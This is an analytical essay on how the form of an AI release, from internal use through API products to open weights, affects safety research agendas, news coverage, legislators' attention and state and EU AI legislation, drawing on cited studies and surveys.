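# Whether releasing AI research as products changes its influence on AI safety and governance

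## Forms of release and how their influence can be judged

Releasing an AI system means making it, or some of its components, available to people outside the organisation that built it. A company can sell access to a new model through a website or an app, let other firms build services on it, post its files for anyone to download, or show it to a handful of partners. It can also keep the model for its own staff and publish a paper about it, or publish nothing. Much of the writing on this choice concerns risk. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* matches categories of risk to levels of access. The choice may also change how much the work influences what safety researchers study, what governments attend to and what rival companies come to treat as normal.

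Developers of prominent AI systems that generate text or images once shared them fairly freely. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and restricted access became more common after 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Smaller models still tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to stay closed.

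### From internal use to full publication

Solaiman places release options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can examine the system and the less control the developer has over what they do with it.

Internal deployment is at the closed end. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The system is past the development stage and does real work, such as writing code or analysing experiments. Outsiders cannot use it, so there is no access to withdraw, and they may not know that it exists. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers would get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. A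 company may still describe a closed system in public, as Google did with its image generator Imagen, but it picks the examples. Solaiman mentions sample images that showed only animals or human silhouettes, which revealed little about the system's biases. Internal use is deployment but not release, a distinction that the online post *Staged release* draws in a footnote and that much of the debate blurs.

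Limited release gives a chosen set of partners or testers access to a system. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can end that access by closing an account. If partners receive the model files, the developer can't take them back and has to trust the partners. Solaiman calls this kind of restriction unreliable because researchers share things within their own circles. It still makes casual copying harder.

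In a product release, customers or the general public use a working system that remains on machines the developer controls. A chat window lets a person do little more than enter requests and read the answers. An application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model, also lets outside firms build services on the model and researchers test it systematically. Some APIs permit fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own examples. Using an API and testing software from the research collective EleutherAI, outsiders inferred the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's GPT-3 service, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares access of this kind to a keycard for certain rooms of a building. The developer can monitor how people use the model, change the rules and revoke access.

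Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, is different in kind from other forms of release. Once a developer posts the weights, anyone can run the model, study its internals or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the files. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers tied to safety instead of a single choice between open and closed. A company can also use both forms of release. OpenAI sells access to its main models but also released an open-weight family called GPT-OSS in August 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

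Many people cannot run a model even if they are free to download it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates availability from access. Running Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took graphics processors costing at least $200,000 in a compressed format and $300,000 in the original one, before the cost of servers. For the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, the figure was $256,000. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer, with some loss of ability. A free chat window therefore reaches many people whom a large open-weight model does not, so ranking systems by openness would be a poor guide to how many people have tried them.

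Full publication adds the training data, code and documentation. Outsiders can then inspect what the model learned from and, if they can pay for the computing, repeat the training. It also cannot be undone. Solaiman's main examples come from groups founded on openness, such as BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers that built the language model BLOOM in public.

Solaiman lists staged release as a separate level, but it is easier to understand as a timetable that several of these forms can follow. For GPT-2, it meant posting the weights of successively larger models over nine months, and none of these steps could be reversed. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. According to *Staged release*, the term has since become vaguer and now mostly describes hosted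 models, which a developer might first offer in a weaker version, to few users, or with features such as fine-tuning switched off. The developer can reverse these steps.

### Research that is also a machine

In AI, publishing research and deploying a system are often a single act. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with members of the field and describes the usual course of a project. Researchers change something in the way they train a model, compare the result with similar models on standard tests and write a paper. They also upload the code, and frequently the trained model, so that others can check the claim. To the researchers this is like sharing a lab notebook, but the uploaded model is a working system that a stranger can build into other software the same afternoon. Shevlane writes that these systems have a kind of "diplomatic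 immunity", because the field treats them as scientific knowledge when they are also potentially hazardous machines.

Developers cannot easily avoid this problem by publishing most of a system and holding back the dangerous part. Microsoft researchers tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They posted the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full system. An API works better because it lets people use the model while the developer keeps the information needed to copy it.

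GPT-3 shows how much the influence of a paper can differ from that of the product based on it. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 and made the model its first commercial product, behind an API with rules and monitoring. The company could see what customers did with the model and could cut them off, but it had no such control over the idea in the paper. That paper, with related work on "scaling laws", indicated that performance rises predictably with more computing power, data and parameters, and several Chinese groups went on to build models of the same type. Connor Leahy, a critic of the decision to publish, told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage was done the moment the paper appeared. That figure is rhetorical, and nobody has measured anything like it. Still, OpenAI's staff took the worry seriously enough to delay the papers, and if Leahy is even roughly right, much of the influence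 people attribute to the product came from the publication.

Shevlane's interpretation is that laboratories govern what they can control. Their rules came to focus on models because models are large and expensive to copy. They mostly published their papers, since papers spread freely and advance careers. A company's choice of release form may therefore reflect which objects it can control more than where it expects the largest effects.

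### Three kinds of influence

Influence on the research agenda is a change in which problems safety researchers work on and which systems they test. It can be seen in papers, code and shared tests. Policy attention is the time and space that officials and legislators give an issue, which can be seen in hearings, bills, statements and surveys. Norms among developers are the practices that companies consider ordinary, such as withholding model weights or publishing system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.

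One release can influence different groups in different ways. A few other companies followed GPT-3's example by selling API access to similar models. The release also made university researchers more anxious about being excluded, since they could query the model but not examine its internals. Whether releasing GPT-3 increased its influence therefore depends on the group in question.

There is good reason to expect release to matter for all three. Kwon and Casper list what happens once a system is on the market: users report problems, researchers analyse it, journalists cover it and competitors examine it in detail. None of this depends on the developer's willingness to talk. Outsiders learn only what the company discloses about an internal system, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the ones the research community understands least. These additional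 channels of information make influence easier after release, but how much influence a company could get by disclosure alone remains an open question.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the influence of a release would require comparing what researchers, legislators and rival firms did after it with what they would have done if the same work had been withheld. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and the available approximations are mostly bad.

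Simply comparing released systems with withheld ones does not show the influence of release, because companies do not choose at random which systems to release. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, examined 86 language models and their scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge marked out of 100. For every 10 points by which a model outscored the best open alternative, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Profit-seeking developers were less likely than others to open their models, though Google, Meta and Microsoft were more likely to do so than other firms. Companies are therefore more likely to sell a system the more it outperforms the free alternatives. If products attract more attention than open models, the whole explanation could be their strength, or the fame and marketing of the companies behind them.

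Comparing the weeks before and after a launch avoids that problem but creates another, because launches come in clusters. Habibi also studied what happened when Meta offered its language model LLaMA, including the weights, to researchers on 24 February 2023. Habibi tracked weekly activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, for about 6,400 people who had contributed to research on language models and a control group of about 4,800 contributors to large projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then rose. Estimates of the overall increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

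That is a large effect, and it survived several checks. But OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA's release. When Habibi excluded data from that date onward, the increase was smaller but still present. The two groups had also begun to diverge somewhat before LLaMA appeared, and there was no record of who used it. Because the control group came from outside AI, the comparison cannot separate LLaMA's effect from that of a wider boom in AI. Habibi therefore declines to make a strong causal claim, which seems right. The result is decent evidence that open weights can stimulate research, but weak evidence of how much. It also cannot distinguish the effect of the weights from that of the announcement, because Meta released both together.

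The effect of access is easier to isolate in medical research. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper and easier for academics to obtain. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared follow-on research from these mice with research from engineered mice outside the agreements, before and after the change. Each mouse was already linked to a published paper, so the agreements changed access to the mouse but not the published finding. This is close to the comparison that is missing for AI. Follow-on research rose significantly for the mice that became easier to get. However, scientists obtaining a laboratory animal are much more like researchers downloading model weights than like millions of people using a chatbot, and the study is not evidence about influence on legislators.

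For AI itself, there are three substitutes, each with a weakness. Surveys taken before and after a launch, such as that of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, can show that opinion changed, but not that the product alone changed it. Cases in which a paper came before the product, as with GPT-3, help separate the influence of the research from that of the product, but some of the response to a product is a delayed response to the paper. Systems that a company announced and then withheld from the public, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, can show whether influence requires general release, but outsiders can study only the withheld systems they have heard of. A model that stayed secret and influenced nobody leaves no record, so the known cases will make withholding look more influential than it usually is.

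With any method, attention is easier to count than effect. Meta reported more than 30 million downloads of models based on LLaMA, but no one knows how many of those downloads led to a research project, let alone a safer system. Habibi similarly concedes that even a perfectly precise estimate based on GitHub activity would matter little, because that activity is only a proxy for research.

Greater influence is not necessarily better. Leahy thought the GPT-3 paper had too much influence because it sped the field towards more powerful systems without an equal gain in safety. Judging the quality of influence requires knowing what kind of work or decision followed. Murray and colleagues found that easier access to the mice brought in new researchers and led them down more varied research paths, which is closer to a measure of quality than a count of papers.

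Releasing GPT-3 through an API may have had a similar effect inside OpenAI. With GPT-2, the company could only decide when to post a larger model, and its discussion of risk centred on large volumes of fake text. The API let it allow some uses of GPT-3 and forbid others, and its guidelines came to cover medical diagnosis, the sorting of tweets by political sentiment and the extraction of personal information. Shevlane argues that having more precise controls led OpenAI to think about harm in more detail. He acknowledges that GPT-3's greater capabilities and the extra time OpenAI had had to consider the risks could also explain the change.

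## How a product launch moves the public and lawmakers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free public website on 30 November 2022. By the following summer, many members of the US Congress were attending briefings on AI, a subject that had interested few of them before. The usual explanation is that people try the system, the press covers it, constituents and lobbyists raise it with officials, and officials act. There is decent evidence for most of this, but little about what constituents did. The sequence is also too simple, because some legislators were among the early users.

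ChatGPT is a useful test of whether release matters because OpenAI had already published most of the research behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a second test in the winter of 2024–25. In both cases, the public and most officials reacted to a product they could use, well after specialists could read the research behind it.

### Nine months with a paper but no chatbot

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 API in November 2021. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a new family of models, the API's default. Ouyang and colleagues described the method that March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to sample requests and to rank the model's answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.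 The raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

ChatGPT was trained with the same method as InstructGPT, with conversations added to the training data, and OpenAI's launch announcement called the two models siblings. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before the chatbot appeared. The launch mostly changed who could use them and how. People no longer had to open a developer account, pay for each block of text or experiment in an interface designed for programmers.

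The InstructGPT paper and similar models were public for about nine months before ChatGPT launched. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) measured news coverage in the six months before the launch and the six months after it, using 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The sites published about 132 such articles a month before the launch and 842 a month afterwards, a little over six times as many. (The paper's abstract gives the rise as tenfold.) The InstructGPT paper was already out when the "before" period began, so the lower figure reflects how much coverage AI received when the research was public but the product was not.

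That is good evidence that the paper alone did not produce the surge, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT alone did, because the later six months also included GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard. Ryazanov and colleagues make no formal causal claim. They found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages, and left out newspapers behind paywalls. Earlier studies that they review found that reporting on AI had already grown steeply from about 2014, although one found a decline after 2018.

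### How the conversation spread

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, written by 1.6 million users between its launch and 1 February 2023. They used a language model to classify each tweet's stance and to infer the user's occupation and country from their profile. About a fifth of the users joined the discussion within the first 12 days. Tweeting fell in mid-December and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment and of a paid version. Of the tweets, 51% were neutral and 31% positive.

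People whose jobs demand programming skills joined the discussion of ChatGPT early, while those whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were less likely to be positive. On 10 December a user tweeted about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, which angered writers, editors and art directors. They were objecting to a finished book rather than a forecast that machines might one day write books.

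The discussion became less favourable over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this to sceptics joining, not to early enthusiasts changing their minds. They gave each user one average score and found that later arrivals were less positive. This fits their explanation, but a single average per person cannot show whether some early users also became less positive. If they are right, a legislator who watched the mood turn in January 2023 was seeing a wider public join the discussion, which is roughly what the step from users to constituents would require.

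A product does not always have this effect. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E was also open to the public in 2022 but attracted considerably less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT drew more because more jobs involve text than pictures, machine-written text is harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT commercial weight. They also contrast ChatGPT's open website with the technical papers and restricted APIs that companies had usually used to introduce models. A product's influence therefore seems to depend on its ease of use and broad relevance as well as on its release.

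The coverage changed in content as well as volume. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, along with who gives the warning and what it is about. After the launch, sentences about AI referred more often to danger and risk, and the coverage centred more on experts and political leaders.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that focused on AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than twice as many as politicians, who wrote 14. People from companies wrote 15 and non-governmental organisations 10, while the remaining four had authors from both industry and universities. Three readers classified each article by whether its main argument concerned a concrete, near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk,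 or no risk. All three kinds became more frequent after the launch, and articles about near-term risks increased much faster than those about hypothetical or existential ones.

No politician wrote about long-term risk. Most of the politicians' articles made no argument about risk, and only three concerned a near-term one. The numbers are small enough for one person to affect them, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk. The study's breakdown by risk also includes 12 articles by politicians, while its list of writers has 14. Newspaper essays are also a poor guide to what politicians do in committee. Still, it is interesting that the parties left much of the public argument about AI to professors, because Swedish parties have traditionally led opinion on technical questions. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research in which Swedish voters followed their parties'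 views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Legislators, staff and lobbyists

Lawmakers in Washington were more easily excited. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who took over the House AI caucus in 2018, told Gulf News that a typical meeting attracted 18 or 20 of the House's 435 members. Dragos Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on AI, contacted the caucus in 2020 and found little political momentum. When he returned in the spring of 2023, he attended a bipartisan briefing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described "a different mood".

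Legislators began using ChatGPT within weeks of its release. In late January 2023, Ted Lieu, a congressman with a computer science degree, introduced a resolution urging Congress to focus on AI. According to LexisNexis, ChatGPT wrote all of it from a two-sentence instruction. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help draft a bill that would regulate it and similar models. Lieu's resolution never left committee, but both stunts demonstrated the technology to other lawmakers in a way that the InstructGPT paper would not have.

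Altman did something similar in May, when he showed members of Congress at a private dinner how ChatGPT could write a floor speech for them. Senator Chuck Schumer's office met close to 100 outside experts, including the heads of AI companies, academics and critics, and professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave introductory lessons. Some legislators asked how AI learns and where its data comes from. Gulf News also quoted Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who thought the friendly tone of Altman's hearing showed how well such private events worked. A company with a popular product gains an audience for its opinions on regulation.

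Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while academics' share fell to 15%. Companies became the largest group of witnesses in the same period that their products became famous, but they had also come to dominate the building of advanced models, which would have made them obvious witnesses anyway.

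There is no comparable record of what constituents asked lawmakers for. Some school districts banned ChatGPT because they expected a lot of machine-written homework, and some of the people writing about it on Twitter were voters. But nobody has counted letters to legislators about AI before and after the launch, so its effect on what constituents asked for can only be inferred.

### What local officials thought before and after

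The best evidence on officials' opinions comes from two surveys that happened to fall on either side of the launch. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 elected officials in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later, all from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first survey came after the InstructGPT paper, so the two surveys, like the news study, compare a time when only the research was public with a time when the product was too.

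The largest change was on the most general question, whether government should regulate AI. Agreement rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 75% to 84% among Democrats, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between the two years in the officials' answers to several questions about what AI would do from 2025 to 2050. With both years combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 59% more political polarisation and 62% more innovation. About 48% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their community, and 17% thought it would increase the number.

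Nor did they find one on any specific policy. Across both years, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Smaller majorities supported stronger antitrust rules, stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions and checks for bias in hiring software. The only proposal a majority opposed was a universal basic income (58%).

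Officials' answers about AI's overall effect in the period to 2100 became more pessimistic, although their answers about the nearer future held steady. Between 2022 and 2023, the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% to 22%, and the share expecting a negative one rose from 35% to 55%. The question was also the outcome measure in a survey experiment, so the wording some officials saw may have influenced these figures, but the change is large.

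The launch and what followed may have made AI seem like government's business without teaching officials much about it. A little over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions on AI, and 57% thought their own government was unlikely to face any in the next few years. The policy answers may also have looked steady because modest changes were hard to detect. Each official saw only five of the 15 policy questions, so comparisons between years rested on far fewer answers than the general question did, and the statistical correction for asking so many questions made detection harder still. The two surveys also reached different people, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. By May 2023 officials had also heard about GPT-4, a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and months of alarming news, so the 18-point rise cannot be attributed to the launch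 alone.

### DeepSeek's paper and DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and a technical report at almost the same time. People could also try V3 on DeepSeek's website. In the report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 Nvidia chips designed for sale in China under US export rules. Specialists noticed at once, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, commented publicly on the small budget. Stock markets hardly reacted, and governments said little.

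On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper, and made it free to use on its website and in a phone app. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any US company. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

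Regulators responded within days. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and two days later it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February, and two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a similar ban that week. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in mid-February.

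The cost estimate that alarmed investors had been public for a month by then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* at the end of January that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention when it came out. This looks like a faster repeat of the InstructGPT story, except that investors had new research to respond to as well as a popular app. R1 was a real advance on V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. People were also nervous about AI that month for other reasons. Trump took office on the day R1 appeared, and the next day he announced Stargate, a data-centre venture for which OpenAI and its partners promised up to $500 billion.

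Another complication is that V3 was already a usable product in December, but a working chatbot on a website did not set off the reaction. The reaction came just after the arrival of a stronger model and an app that very large numbers of Americans had installed. For policy attention, then, formal release may matter less than the moment when a system becomes popular enough for people outside the field to talk about it.

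The kind of reaction also depended on the product. Italy's data protection regulator can order a service to stop collecting personal data, and a government can remove an app from its staff's phones, but neither measure would make sense against a technical report. The Italian regulator restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its launch. It acted against DeepSeek only ten days after the release of R1, presumably because regulators had dealt with a chatbot before. The argument over export controls on chips didn't require a product, since officials could have had it in December 2024 from the V3 report alone.

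### The attention that came before ChatGPT

Officials had been discussing AI for years before November 2022, when political interest in it is commonly said to have begun. The Stanford-based AI Index (2021) found that mentions of AI and machine learning were still rising in 2020 in the proceedings of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, although they fell in Canada's. The US House had formed an AI caucus in 2017, and the Senate formed one in 2019.

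The states were busier, considering about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). A political scientist interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) found 181 from 2018 to 2022. Much of this legislation concerned government's own use of AI, though it increasingly addressed private uses such as insurance pricing. In 2022, at least 17 states introduced general AI bills or resolutions, and Colorado, Illinois, Vermont and Washington enacted some.

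Jacobson and colleagues think the lack of attention had advantages. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Few politicians had a party line on AI, so sponsors could present a bill as a matter of insurance, say, and avoid subjects on which the parties were already fighting. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. Bills presented this way often won support from both parties. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and proposals more demanding. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited answered the survey, so the argument relies more on the case studies. Even so, a famous product may draw legislators' attention to a subject and also make it harder for them to agree about it.

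Europe's rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many purposes, were well advanced before ChatGPT launched. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, in April 2021, regulated systems mainly by their intended use and had no specific rules for systems without one. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, added an article that largely exempted general-purpose systems unless someone put them to a regulated use. France's draft of May 2022 instead placed duties on the companies that make these systems if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The member states' ambassadors had settled on a version of that approach by late November 2022, days before ChatGPT's launch, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

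ChatGPT probably changed what the Act required, although it did not put general-purpose AI into the Act. The ministers' 2022 text left most of the detail for the Commission to decide later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products run, and said that companies offering generative AI should disclose when content was machine-made and summarise the copyrighted material used in training. The final agreement that December regulated the models themselves and set stricter rules for the most powerful. None of those elements was in the ministers' text. GPT-4 and the warnings of early 2023 also came between the two versions, so the launch can explain only part of the change.

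More attention did not always lead to stricter rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for foundation models and argued for self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies building such models.

### From bills to laws

The American figures form a rough series from the year of the launch to 2026. The bill counts in the table come from Hatz and colleagues for 2022 and 2023, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025) for 2024 and 2025, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) for 2026. MultiState tracks legislation for clients, and Engine represents start-ups. The 2022 figure is calculated from a reported 440% rise to 191 bills in 2023. The counts of witnesses and laws are Stanford's, and the law counts for 2023 and 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

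| Year | Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | AI bills introduced in the states | AI bills the states enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18 | about 35 | – |
| 2023 | 131 | 191 | 49 |
| 2024 | – | 634 | 131 |
| 2025 | 102 | 1,208 | 150 |
| 2026 | – | more than 1,500 | – |

The trackers define an AI bill differently, so small differences between their counts aren't meaningful. One source that Hatz and colleagues cite counts 14 state AI laws enacted in 2023, while Stanford counts 49. But the order of events is clear enough. Hearings jumped in the first year after the launch and then levelled off. Members of Congress introduced 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State bills increased more than fivefold in the first year, more than tripled in the second and nearly doubled in the third. By 2025 the launch was more than two years old, and later products, deepfakes and the example of other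 states must account for much of the growth.

Mentions of AI also increased in legislatures elsewhere, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that they were still rising worldwide in 2024. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) describes a new collection of speeches about AI and work from 33 national parliaments, covering January 2023 to April 2026. The paper explains that the collection starts then because generative AI had already created a new political environment. That is a reasonable choice, but without earlier speeches the collection cannot show what the launch changed.

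Most of the bills failed. By one count, only 136 of 1,136 state bills became law in 2025, about 12%, and just 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws. The success rate in Congress was very low throughout. One bill that did pass was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

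Presidents acted faster, but their successors could undo what they did. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT was released. Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept passing them, and 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

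The subjects of the bills changed more slowly than their number. Government's own use of AI, a main concern before 2022, was still the most common theme in 2025, with 223 bills in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. But bills on AI and health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026). Bills aimed at private companies rose from 86 to 589 over the same two years, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

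The influence of released products is easiest to trace with chatbots. In March 2025 Utah required mental health chatbots to tell users that they are AI and banned them from selling users' personal health information. Over the following months, press coverage of lawsuits over a teenager's suicide after conversations with an AI companion led US lawmakers and regulators to look harder at these products. The cases arose because the public was using the systems at home. That October, California passed a law on "companion" chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and adds protections for children. Engine found that by 2026 state legislators were moving away from broad AI frameworks and towards narrower rules for particular products, focusing mainly on chatbots and children.

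## How released systems change what researchers study

Researchers pay attention to a new product because they can run experiments on it, while legislators do so because other people are talking about it. A popular system may also make related work easier to fund and publish, and its failures give researchers something to explain.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Interviewees described a cycle. After an influential paper, many groups apply the new method to one task after another, because such projects are easy and usually succeed. When the obvious applications run out, researchers look harder at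 the method's flaws, such as bias and the difficulty of seeing how it works, and much safety research starts at that point. Several interviewees thought the surge of work on prompting chatbots belonged to the first phase of this cycle, and one called it "ChatGPT for X".

Convenience strongly influences which projects get done. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one interviewee said. Researchers who once wrote their own code came to share software libraries and then trained models. New students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months. Interviewees compared such tools to funding. A free model lets a group take on work it could not otherwise afford, but it also makes any project that cannot use the model look expensive.

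Reviewers can reinforce this. One interviewee thought that papers breaking with the dominant approach got bad reviews, and another complained that reviewers now expected academics to match the accuracy of Google's systems. Interviewees also recalled that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in the early 2000s to demand yearly performance figures from its grant holders, which helped make test scores the field's main measure of progress. That example shows that funders can influence a field, but not that they favour work on released products. The interviewees' views may not be typical, because most were at Western institutions and some took part because others had recommended them.

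### Language research after ChatGPT

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 papers on language models posted online between January 2018 and September 2023. Language-model papers rose from 0.8% of all papers in the category "Computers and Society" before 2023 to 16% in 2023. Among the language-model papers, the share on applications of ChatGPT and similar systems rose from 0.9% to 7%, and the share on societal implications quadrupled. Human feedback was also among the fastest-growing topics.

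Some of this growth was bound to happen, since nobody could study applications of ChatGPT before it existed, and "ChatGPT" was one of the search terms used to find the papers. The rise in Computers and Society is harder to explain this way, because the search terms also included "language model" and "GPT-3", which should have found earlier papers on social effects if many people had been writing them.

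Much of the new work came from people new to NLP. In 2023, half of the first authors had never co-written an NLP paper, up from 41% the year before. Many came from computer vision, software engineering or security, and they tended to use language models in their home fields. Researchers with an NLP background published more on how the models reason and work internally. So the surge probably redirected fewer established researchers than the totals suggest. Easier access to engineered mice similarly brought newcomers into medical research.

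The companies that built many of the models were contributing a smaller share of the research. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together accounted for 19.3% of the papers before 2023 and 13.0% in 2023, and Google's share fell by almost half. Meanwhile, outside researchers, who knew less about the commercial systems than the companies did, were writing more about them.

Researchers' interest in language models lasted. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but these papers still rose from under 4% of accepted papers in 2022 to about 19% in 2025.

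ChatGPT came too late to explain much of the first jump. Four of the five conferences had closed submissions for their 2023 meetings by the end of January, two months after the launch, so most researchers had begun their work before ChatGPT was available. They could already use GPT-3's API and a growing number of open models. The much larger rise between 2023 and 2025 fits a product effect better, although by then there were many products, many open-weight models and a great deal of investment. Khanbayov and Kurban make no claim about causes.

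Khanbayov and Kurban's figures for diffusion models, the type of system behind most AI image generators, follow a similar pattern. The number of papers rose from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025. They trace the topic's emergence to a 2020 paper, but the steepest growth came after August 2022, when Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion and anyone with a good graphics card could experiment on a strong image generator. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, grew smoothly in these years, without a comparable release.

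The upheaval looks smaller when measured by topic. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted NLP papers from two periods into 70 topics. In 39 of them, covering 62% of all the papers, neither period supplied more than 60% of the topic's papers, after adjusting for the number of papers in each period. Most of the field's subjects therefore survived, but the systems under study may still have changed a lot, because a researcher can keep working on translation while switching from a purpose-built program to GPT-4.

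### Hosted models, open weights and shared tools

Movva and colleagues found that research on BERT, an older language model from Google, shrank, along with research on what happens inside models. They suggest that closed systems may be partly responsible. Researchers can send a hosted model thousands of requests and count how often it gives a false, biased or dangerous answer, but they cannot see its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. The developer can also change the model or withdraw it, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

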